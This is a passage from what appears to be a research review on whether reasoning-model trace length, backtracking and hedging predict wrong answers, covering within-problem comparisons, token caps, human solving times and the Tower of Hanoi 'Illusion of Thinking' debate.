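A related design compares different models' answers to the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gave each problem and each model its own baseline and adjusted for length. On H-ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, traces with wrong answers had 0.435 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters than traces with right answers. The density of self-corrections did not differ detectably between the two groups on H-ARC or on a second set of tasks.

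This seems to conflict with the finding that review is associated with wrong answers. But review includes harmless restatement as well as self-correction, and adjusting for length removes any effect that self-correction has by lengthening the trace. Separate baselines for problems and models also leave some difficulty uncontrolled, because a problem can be unusually hard for one model. Comparing a single model's repeated attempts at the same problem avoids this.

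The failed-step fraction has a different limitation. It counts every abandoned branch, whether or not the branch could have led to the answer. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases using logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles, for which a program can check whether a solution is still reachable. Half of the switches that a keyword method flagged as premature were justified, because the model was leaving a branch that could no longer succeed.

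Traces in which Qwen3-8B abandoned a promising hypothesis had only 1.07 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same type of puzzle. Abandoning the hypothesis mainly used up tokens, as the model typically spent 21% of the trace elsewhere before returning to it. Traces in which the model drew a conclusion that did not follow from what it had established had 2.90 times the odds of being wrong. Bad deductions may therefore explain more errors than abandoned hypotheses do.

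However, Li and colleagues did not compare attempts at the same puzzle, so differences in difficulty may remain. Their measure of premature abandonment is also noisy. Expert annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps it flagged, and such noise tends to pull an odds ratio towards 1.

### Choosing one answer out of 64

To test whether the correlations are causal, Feng and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and for each problem kept the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. Accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% higher than with a random choice. Choosing the shortest answer or the one with the least review also helped most models, but by less. Claude 3.7 estimated the failed-step fraction without seeing the correct answers, and it was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so it probably wasn't just picking out the answers it knew to be right.

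Feng and colleagues describe this as causal evidence because they changed the rule for choosing an answer while keeping the candidates the same. The test shows that using their rule improves the choice of answer, but not that failed steps cause wrong answers, because every trace was complete before the rule was applied. Similarly, choosing the hospital patient with the lowest temperature will usually identify one of the healthier patients, but this doesn't show that fever causes illness.

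Choosing short attempts can affect accuracy very differently from cutting attempts short, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem begin with a good approach, take 4,000 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other half begin with a bad approach, take 12,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. The correlation between length and correctness is then −0.61, although difficulty is fixed. Choosing the shortest of 64 attempts would raise accuracy from 60% to 90%. But stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens would lower it to 45%, because the attempts that began badly would be stopped before they could recover.

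The failed-step fraction could work the same way, because attempts that begin badly also contain more abandoned steps. Feng and colleagues have better causal evidence from a separate experiment, in which they removed failed branches and let the model continue.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. On 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 13 percentage points amounts to about 1.5 to 4 problems. The error bars come from resampling the 64 answers to each problem, so they do not reflect how the gain might change with a different set of problems.

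Selection can also fail badly. On 180 HARP questions, choosing Qwen's shortest answer, or the one with the least review, reduced its accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen the questions in training, which would also cast doubt on its correlations on HARP.

A few broken outputs could also explain the result. If one attempt in 20 stops almost at once without an answer, 64 attempts will include at least one such failure 96% of the time, and selecting the shortest attempt will then select a failure. Such failures would barely affect a correlation over all attempts.

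### When accuracy rises and then falls

A correlation measures only a straight-line trend, so it can miss cases where attempts of intermediate length do best. Su and colleagues found such a case by ranking each question's attempts from shortest to longest. Every question contributes one attempt to each rank, so all ranks have the same mix of difficulty.

The rise and fall appeared in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. In the fourth, DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest attempts were the most accurate, and accuracy declined as attempts got longer. The shortest attempt was correct on more than 60% of questions in every combination, and on more than 80% for DeepScaleR.

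Su and colleagues also found that on 5% to 10% of questions, the second-longest attempt was right and the longest was wrong. They interpret this as excessive reasoning spoiling a correct answer. But the model wrote the two attempts separately, and the longer one does not continue the shorter one, so the finding cannot show what would happen if a particular trace were longer.

In the same study, DeepScaleR and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model each wrote more on MATH questions that only that model always solved than on questions that both always solved. The DeepSeek model averaged 2,323 tokens on questions that both always solved, 3,126 on those that only it always solved, and 4,012 on those that only DeepScaleR always solved. Failure cannot explain the rise from 2,323 to 3,126, because every attempt in those two groups was correct, so the questions themselves must have required more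 text.

The pattern did not hold for questions that a model never solved. Both models wrote less on MATH questions that neither ever solved than on those that only DeepSeek's model never solved. DeepSeek's model averaged 6,500 tokens on the first group and 7,387 on the second. Su and colleagues suggest that models fail to recognise how hard the hardest questions are and reason too little. Some of those questions may instead have faulty answer keys. A model would then write a trace of ordinary length, reach the right answer and be marked wrong every time.

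### Partly solvable questions

*To Think or Not to Think* found that length matters on questions with a pass rate between 25% and 75%, estimated from 64 answers per question. Results for Gemma and a distilled Llama model were broadly similar to those for Qwen3, though less clear in places.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring the effect in percentage points. Suppose writing a very long trace lowers the log-odds of success by 1 on every question. Accuracy would fall by 23 points on a question with a 50% pass rate, but by only about 8 points at 95% and 3 points at 5%. The finding can still help identify where a change in length might alter the most answers, but it doesn't show that length relates differently to success on easy, middling and hard questions.

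Measuring length relative to a question's correct answers, as the researchers did, also creates a slight apparent peak in accuracy near the average correct length, even if length is irrelevant. If a question has only three correct answers, for example, none of their lengths can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations from their average, while wrong answers can be any distance away. This effect should be small on partly solvable questions, where at least 17 of the 64 answers are correct.

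A greater weakness is the small number of questions. The reported counts imply that each combination of Qwen3 model and benchmark had only 20 to 82 partly solvable questions. Sixty-four attempts per question are enough to measure accuracy well on those questions, but other questions might give a different curve.

### Stuck attempts and token caps

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) took 150 problems from five mathematics benchmarks, drew ten answers to each from two distilled DeepSeek models, and removed problems that a model always or never solved. On the same problem, wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7-billion-parameter model.

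The gap is large, but an average doesn't show whether most wrong answers are somewhat longer or a few are extremely long. Yi and colleagues print a trace, generated under a budget of 16,000 tokens, that ends in a stream of broken text, mostly the word "Wait". Suppose right answers average 5,000 tokens and half of the wrong ones get stuck and run to 16,000. The gap would be 5,500 tokens even if the other wrong answers also averaged 5,000. Stopping the stuck attempts earlier would save tokens but wouldn't make their answers correct.

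Token caps can also link length to failure within a single problem. Suppose a model without a cap would solve a problem in 70% of its attempts, regardless of their length, and half of all its attempts need more than 8,000 tokens. With a cap at 8,000, the shorter half would still be right 70% of the time, but the longer half would never reach an answer. Length would then strongly predict failure, but only because of the cap.

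Su and colleagues capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, which probably affected their MATH results. Wrong answers from DeepSeek's model averaged 6,521 tokens on MATH. If the wrong answers that finished averaged 4,000 tokens, about 63% of all wrong answers must have hit the cap. Su and colleagues acknowledge that some long attempts may fail because of the cap.

The cap matters much less for the same model on GSM8K, where right answers averaged 667 tokens and wrong ones 842. Accuracy still rose and then fell with length there, which is the best evidence in their study that the cap isn't the only cause of the decline. Li and colleagues handle the problem more directly by counting traces that ran out of tokens separately from wrong answers.

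### Backtracking in 6,000 AIME traces

Repeated attempts at a problem control for difficulty only if the analysis compares attempts at the same problem. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 100 traces from Qwen3-8B on each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model, with its reasoning mode off, score each line for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. They counted a burst whenever two or more lines that reconsidered earlier work began within 500 words of each other.

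On AIME 2024, correct traces averaged 1.9 bursts and wrong traces 4.8. But these averages pool traces from different problems, so difficulty could account for much of the difference. Length could too, since the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong trace had 14,898. Correct and wrong traces had about the same number of bursts per 1,000 words, roughly 0.33 and 0.32. Under a stricter definition of backtracking, wrong traces had somewhat more per 1,000 words, roughly 0.27 compared with 0.21 for correct traces.

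Right and wrong traces differ more clearly in when backtracking occurs. In the last twentieth of AIME 2024 traces, 4% to 5% of lines were backtracks in right traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Length alone can't explain this, because the comparison uses the share of lines at the same relative position. A simple explanation is that models that have found the answer end by confirming it, while those that haven't are still searching. Early backtracking was also common in right traces, so it isn't in itself a sign of failure.

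Their filtering results come closer to a within-problem test. Keeping only traces of up to 10,000 words raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.2% to 82.9%, while a filter based only on bursts reached 77.8% and discarded more traces. If these figures are averages over problems, as their method for setting cutoffs suggests, discarding more traces from hard problems than from easy ones could not by itself raise accuracy. The gain would then mean that shorter attempts at the same problem were right more often than longer ones.

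A cutoff of 2,000 words gave only 10.0% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. Stopping traces early based on their bursts gave 73.5% on AIME 2024 at the same point, almost the same as using no filter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi treat the low scores as evidence that strict cutoffs are destructive and that burst-based stopping is better. However, the low scores equal 3/30 and 2/30, which would result if problems with no remaining traces counted as zero and every remaining trace was right. If so, the scores show only that most problems had no trace under 2,000 words.

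### Problems that drop out

A problem that a model always or never solves contributes nothing to a within-problem correlation, because correctness equals its mean on every attempt. Su and colleagues and *To Think or Not to Think* report counts that show how many problems this removes.

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
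| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | MATH | 10 | 3,489 | 3,122 | 889 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | MATH | 10 | 5,354 | 1,424 | 722 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 64 | 284 | 191 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 64 | 309 | 165 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 64 | 357 | 122 | 21 |

A within-problem analysis would use 42% of the MATH problems for DeepSeek's model but 19% for DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR's remaining problems are probably harder on average, because it is the stronger model and always solves many of the easier ones. If it showed a stronger correlation between length and success, the harder problems could explain this, rather than a difference in how the models reason. Problem fixed effects therefore control for difficulty within each model, but they can make difficulty a confounder when models are compared.

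An evaluator could restrict the comparison to problems that both models sometimes solve, but this would leave even fewer problems. Drawing more attempts per problem helps keep hard problems in the comparison. A problem with a 2% pass rate has an 18% chance of yielding at least one right answer in 10 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Such a problem would still contribute little, since almost all of its attempts would be wrong.

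The method also requires attempts that differ. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that the share of redundant reasoning varied more between correct attempts at the same problem for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model than for QwQ and Qwen3. The paper concludes that trace length reflects struggle in the DeepSeek models but is mostly a fixed habit in the others. The evidence is indirect because it concerns redundancy rather than length, and it comes from only two or three correct attempts per problem. If the conclusion is right, a within-problem correlation found in one family of models may not hold in another.

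### Length differences that come from training

Training can also create a link between length and failure. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples several answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the others. *To Think or Not to Think* and Yi and colleagues use a version that divides each answer's score equally among its tokens. If two wrong answers each score −1, each token in a 1,000-token answer receives a penalty of 0.001, while each token in a 10,000-token answer receives a penalty of only 0.0001.

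Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and encourages short right answers more per token than long ones. Over many updates, this could make a model's wrong answers longer than its right answers to the same problem, even if long reasoning did not contribute to the errors.

Rewards for short answers do not reliably prevent this. *To Think or Not to Think* trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that fell as answers got longer. Answers became shorter at first, but their average length later rose again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that continued pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete solutions. They did not test whether dividing by length contributed.

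Su and colleagues instead trained the models to prefer the shorter of two sampled answers, whether or not it was right. Average length fell by about 30% to 60%, mostly because wrong answers got shorter, while accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. If excess length had caused most of the errors, removing so much of it should have clearly improved accuracy. The result better fits the view that many long attempts were already failing, although the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

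## People and models on the same problems

Human solving times measure a problem's difficulty without using any model's results. If a model writes more on the problems that take people longer, its token use reflects the problems and not just chance in its own attempts. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found this pattern on seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC the most.

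*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, reports correlations between human time and trace length of 0.34 to 0.89 within tasks. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report an average within-task correlation of 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1 and a correlation of 0.97 between task averages. The 0.97 comes from only seven points, and tasks as far apart as arithmetic and ARC strongly influence it.

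All of these comparisons are across problems, so any difference between problems can contribute to the correlation, including reading time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which had people and models choose between possible explanations, found a correlation of 0.67 between problem length and human response time. If trace length were equally correlated with problem length, and nothing else linked it to response time, trace length and response time would still correlate at 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45. The two remained related after the researchers removed the effect of problem length from both. The relationship also did not change significantly when they kept only correct answers, so selection on correctness does not seem to explain it.

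### Three objections and the replies

The journal that published the study later ran three critical letters, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Dujmović (2026) argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is an empirical fact worth explaining, and did not claim that people and models use the same algorithm. Problem difficulty, as a common cause, is enough to produce the correlation, since people and models can both take longer on hard problems for different reasons.

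Hu (2026) argued that a trace may help a model generate its next words without recording the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can predict how long people take even if the trace is not faithful. They are right about prediction, but Hu's objection still applies to anyone who treats token use as a measure of how much work a model did.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks, including a condition with no reasoning trace, and accuracy barely changed on five. They argue that if the correlation reflected human-like reasoning, longer traces should have improved performance and shorter ones harmed it.

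This doesn't follow for easy problems. All the reasoning models in the original data solved every arithmetic problem, so more tokens could not have helped, just as more time does not help a person who has already added two numbers correctly. The condition without a trace is better evidence, because if a model does as well without a trace, the tokens it usually writes don't measure what the problem requires.

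Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned to write more on hard problems because their training data paired such problems with longer demonstrations. Earlier work cited by Hu and Wang counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Models fine-tuned to imitate a reasoning model's traces followed human times less closely than the original did, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.64.

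The two sides also disagree about arithmetic. On 12 sums, Vankov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B used about as many tokens for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers. Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on 168 problems, comparing easier with harder sums in four respects, such as the number of digits and whether the sum required carrying. The harder sums had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were the same 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which hardly changed the length of arithmetic traces, so they are weaker evidence than 48 independent comparisons would be. Still, a nearly perfect record on 16 comparisons suggests that token use does depend on the structure of a sum.

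Hu and Wang's main finding is that the correlation between trace length and human time stays the same at low, medium and high effort. They interpret this as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens. But the settings changed trace length only modestly on most tasks, so the correlation was unlikely to change much. Even doubling the length of every trace would not have changed it, because they correlated logarithms, and doubling adds the same constant to the logarithm of each length.

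### Successful and failed attempts at one puzzle

A correlation across problems cannot show whether people and models spend their extra time in the same kinds of attempt. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* examined this with the data that de Varda and colleagues released. The main analysis uses six open-weight reasoning models and H-ARC, a set of 400 ARC puzzles with 4,091 human attempts.

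The rank correlation between trace length and human time across puzzles ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 for the five models with enough data. Human time therefore accounts for at most 9% of the variation in how a model's traces rank by length. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model included for comparison, had a correlation of −0.05.

Models' failed traces were on average about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones, while people's failed attempts were about 8% shorter than their successful ones. To compare attempts at the same puzzle, Han-yu Wang fitted a regression with problem fixed effects:

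log(duration) = group baseline + problem baseline + β × correct + γ × correct × model.

Duration is in seconds for people and tokens for models, "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "model" is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The coefficient β is the difference in log duration between people's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle, and γ is that difference for models minus the difference for people. The estimate of γ was −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50), so the ratio of successful to failed duration is about half as large for models as for people.

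In separate regressions for people and models, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' failed traces were about 31% longer than their successful ones. Comparing attempts at the same puzzle removes about two thirds of the models' unadjusted gap on the log scale.

### Opposite slopes within and between puzzles

The human results show why an analyst has to separate differences within problems from differences between them. A method named after the economist Yair Mundlak does this by adding each problem's average to the regression:

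log(duration) = α + β₁ × *c* + β₂ × *c̄*,

where *c* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *c̄* is the share of attempts at that problem that succeeded. Two attempts at the same problem have the same *c̄*, so β₁ is the slope within a problem. Averaging the equation over all attempts at a problem turns *c* into *c̄*, so the slope between problems is β₁ + β₂.

| | Slope within a puzzle | Slope between puzzles |
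|---|---|---|
| People | +0.24 | −0.54 |
| Models, pooled | −0.23 | −1.21 |

People spend longer on an attempt that succeeds than on one that fails at the same puzzle, but they spend less time on puzzles that more people solve. The raw slope is a weighted average of these two, and the weights are the shares of the variation in correctness that lie within and between puzzles. People's raw slope is only +0.08, which implies that about a fifth of the variation lies between puzzles:

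0.79 × 0.241 + 0.21 × (−0.535) = 0.08.

The two relationships nearly cancel, so an evaluator who looked only at the raw comparison would think that time has little to do with success. For models, both relationships are negative, so the raw comparison exaggerates the difference within a puzzle.

Adjusting for a difficulty label would not have solved this problem. A supplement to *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* reports the human analysis with an adjustment for difficulty, estimated from the models' results. The slope was +0.09, almost the same as with no adjustment. The models' results are evidently a poor guide to which puzzles take people longer, and only a separate baseline for each puzzle recovered the slope of +0.24.

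The released data do not identify participants, so that slope compares different people on the same puzzle and doesn't show that thinking longer helps people succeed. Careful people may both take longer and solve more. Success on H-ARC also requires building the whole answer grid, whereas someone who gives up can stop at any point. When Han-yu Wang adjusted for the number of edits to the grid, the slope fell from 0.24 to 0.13. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so some people gave up early and others worked hard without success.

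Han-yu Wang proposes that an agent continues while it expects the next step to improve the answer enough to justify the step. Each step takes people time and effort, while training may reward a model for writing more whether or not it helps. This explanation fits the results on H-ARC, but the same results could arise if the regression doesn't fully control for how difficult the problems are for the models.

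### How much difficulty remains for the models

Each model produced only one output per puzzle, so no model has both a success and a failure on the same puzzle. The slope for models therefore comes from comparing different models, and it can still reflect puzzles that are unusually hard for one of them.

The regression that combines people and models also has the weakness of giving each problem one baseline for both groups. People supply most of the attempts, so the models' traces are adjusted mainly for how long people took, which on H-ARC is only weakly related to how much models write. If sharing a baseline did not distort the combined estimate of γ, that estimate would be close to the difference between slopes fitted separately for each group. The table compares the two values on H-ARC and on two other sets from the released data, INTUIT (intuitive reasoning about short stories) and Cortes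 (relational reasoning).

| | People's slope, fitted alone | Models' slope, fitted alone | Models minus people | Combined estimate (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.51 | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Cortes | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.97 |

The two methods agree on INTUIT and roughly agree on H-ARC, which supports a real difference between people and models on those tasks. But the human slope on INTUIT is not clearly different from zero, so the evidence that people's successful attempts last longer comes from H-ARC and Cortes.

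On Cortes, fitting people and models together instead of separately barely changes the human slope, but it changes the models' slope from +0.31 to −0.50, even though both regressions use the same 348 model outputs. The combined regression has about 233 human attempts per problem and only six model outputs. The separate regression is more informative about the models because it compares them only with each other. In that regression, their successful traces are about 36% longer than their failed ones, the opposite of the result on H-ARC.

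Even that result is fragile, because five of the six models made only five errors each on Cortes, and the sixth made eight. If all six failed the same five problems, those problems would drop out of a within-problem comparison, and the slope would depend on the sixth model's three other errors. The Cortes data contain too few errors to establish whether models' failed traces are longer or shorter on the same problem.

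H-ARC has the opposite imbalance, since the models failed most of the puzzles. QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of the 298 for which it had a scorable answer. The few successes probably come from puzzles that suit these models, and human solving times may not identify those puzzles. When Han-yu Wang sorted the puzzles into quarters by human accuracy, failed traces were also longer within nearly every quarter, but human accuracy may not identify the puzzles that suit the models either.

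DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also gave much longer wrong answers than right ones on Cortes, by 1.41 standard deviations of log length. This comparison does not control for the problem, but it agrees with Althoubi's finding that length can predict errors in models without reasoning training.

### The wording of failed traces

Failed traces also differ from successful ones in wording. Besides the extra hedging in failed H-ARC traces, Han-yu Wang found more repetition in failed Cortes traces, again with length, problem and model held fixed. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in failed traces, and the share of distinct words was 4.1 points lower.

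Neither difference appears on both tasks. Failed H-ARC traces were, if anything, slightly less repetitive than successful ones, and the difference in hedging on Cortes was too uncertain to interpret. The hedging result on H-ARC is better supported because it is based on over a thousand failed traces. The repetition result on Cortes is based on 33, so a few traces stuck in a loop could account for much of the extra repetition.

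## Experiments with puzzles built to a set difficulty

Experimenters can also build puzzles to a chosen size instead of labelling existing problems. Adding a disk or a block makes a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, and a program can check every move, so no human has to grade the answers. Models are also less likely to have memorised the solutions to these puzzles than those to competition problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower, possibly because the 2024 problems had leaked into their training data.

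As with other structural labels, a bigger puzzle isn't always harder. Bigger puzzles also usually need more steps and a longer written answer, may offer more possible moves at each step, and probably resemble fewer puzzles in the training data. Any of these differences could lower accuracy.

### Four puzzles and three regimes

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

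| Puzzle | Size *n* | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Actor–agent pairs | Roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy and token use of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

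On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds failed almost every time. Token use rose with puzzle size, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was sharpest for o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop in token use as a sign of a fundamental limit on how models scale their reasoning.

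The fall in token use also affects how length correlates with accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of three sizes, using 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tokens per attempt, and solves 100%, 60% and 0% of them. Its wrong answers average 13,571 tokens and its right ones 6,875. If the experimenter adds 100 attempts at each of two larger sizes, which the model always fails after 5,000 tokens, the average for wrong answers drops to 8,529. The experimenter's choice of sizes has then shrunk the gap between wrong and right answers by three quarters.

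This design controls for difficulty among attempts at the same puzzle size, because each size is a single problem. However, the researchers analysed only responses in the requested format. If long solutions break the format more often, this filter creates a selection effect that grows with puzzle size.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Critics argued that the results reflected the experiment's own restrictions. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. At that rate, a 12-disk solution would take about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution would take about 82,000, which is over the limit. The comment also cites outputs in which a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid excessive length. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan,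 2025) estimates eight tokens per move, which also puts the limit at about 13 disks.

This does not match the reported failures, although Khan and colleagues say it does. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Running out of space cannot explain a wrong move that early. Shojaee and colleagues also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

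*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether the output limit explained the collapse by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so shorter outputs did not remove the collapse. However, a mistake at any stage still made the whole solution wrong.

The objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. They have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They reply that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

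Not every model collapsed that early. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Boat capacity mattered more than the number of pairs, probably because a small boat leaves few valid routes and a larger one lets the solver repeat a simple pattern. Ranking these puzzles by number of pairs would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

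The third objection was that the models could not use tools. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, and they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini without tools sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. When it could run Python, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, failed that puzzle even with Python. This evidence comes from individual conversations, so it doesn't show how often the models would succeed.

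Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test whether models can carry out many steps themselves, and that tools would hide this. That is reasonable, but it limits what can be concluded from the collapse. The number of disks makes Hanoi hard mainly when the model must write out every move, because a program for 15 disks is no longer than a program for five.

### How small errors produce a collapse

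If each move is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless solution to an *n*-disk Hanoi puzzle is

*p*^(2ⁿ − 1).

The table assumes that the model follows the shortest solution and cannot correct a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% reliable per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
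| 12 | 4,095 | Practically nil | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically nil | Practically nil | 4% |

If a model is 99.9% reliable on every move, regardless of the number of disks, its accuracy on the whole puzzle still falls from 97% with five disks to 36% with ten and almost zero with 15. The fall looks abrupt because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. Accuracy is 60% with nine disks, 36% with ten, 13% with 11 and 1.7% with 12.

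The same calculation reproduces two of the three regimes. If an ordinary model gets 99% of moves right and a reasoning model 99.9%, the gap in their success rates on whole puzzles is 6 percentage points with three disks, 70 with eight and less than 2 with 12. The reasoning model's advantage grows and then nearly disappears, although each model's accuracy per move stays the same. The calculation does not explain why ordinary models sometimes did better on the smallest puzzles.

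Shojaee and colleagues argue against a related explanation, that random sampling of tokens causes the errors in long answers. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It failed on puzzles with eight or more disks, compared with nine or more when it sampled normally. But a model can make mistakes without random sampling. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so many attempts at one puzzle size provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

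The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a constant error rate. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came around move 100, which suggests about 99% reliability per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, but its accuracy was nearly perfect. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks (before move 50) than with ten (after more than 100 moves). Moves therefore seem to become less reliable as the puzzle grows, the answer gets longer, or both.

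### Separating length from size

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the length of the answer while keeping the number of disks fixed. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and told the models how to calculate each move. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, so neither extra disks nor the need to find a strategy fully explains the collapse.

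They found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. In their model, small errors in the attention mechanism, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses, accumulate until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. The accuracy formula has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and a number *q* that roughly counts the ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

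accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If accuracy is 50% at some length, this formula gives 94% at half that length and 16% at twice that length. If errors were independent, the figures would be 71% and 25%. A model can therefore seem almost perfect on short puzzles and then lose accuracy quickly as the puzzles get longer, as Claude did.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit once the model had to follow a fixed procedure, so the model may have used different methods for numbers of different lengths. A different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well, so the fit supports gradual accumulation but does not establish the mechanism.

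Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models an algorithm for both Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and saw no improvement. They concluded that models struggle to execute steps even when they don't have to find them. That conclusion is fair for Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm only describes a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

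Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy for both puzzles and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. On Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. These hard moves differed between models, so their difficulty depended at least partly on the model.

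This difference affects whether voting can fix the errors. If wrong answers always agree, a majority vote of three reduces an 8% error rate to 1.8% but raises a 60% error rate to 65%. This problem does not show up in the average reliability per move, because a few bad moves among 200 barely change the average.

### Results from newer models

Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and newer models do better in at least some settings. In their study, models failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers on each side, which takes 24 moves. Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 vote on moves and look ahead when its answers disagreed. At low reasoning effort and without tools, it solved the puzzle with 17 checkers on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The comparison overstates how much the models themselves improved, because GPT-5.2 also had the optimal strategy and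 a procedure for catching errors.

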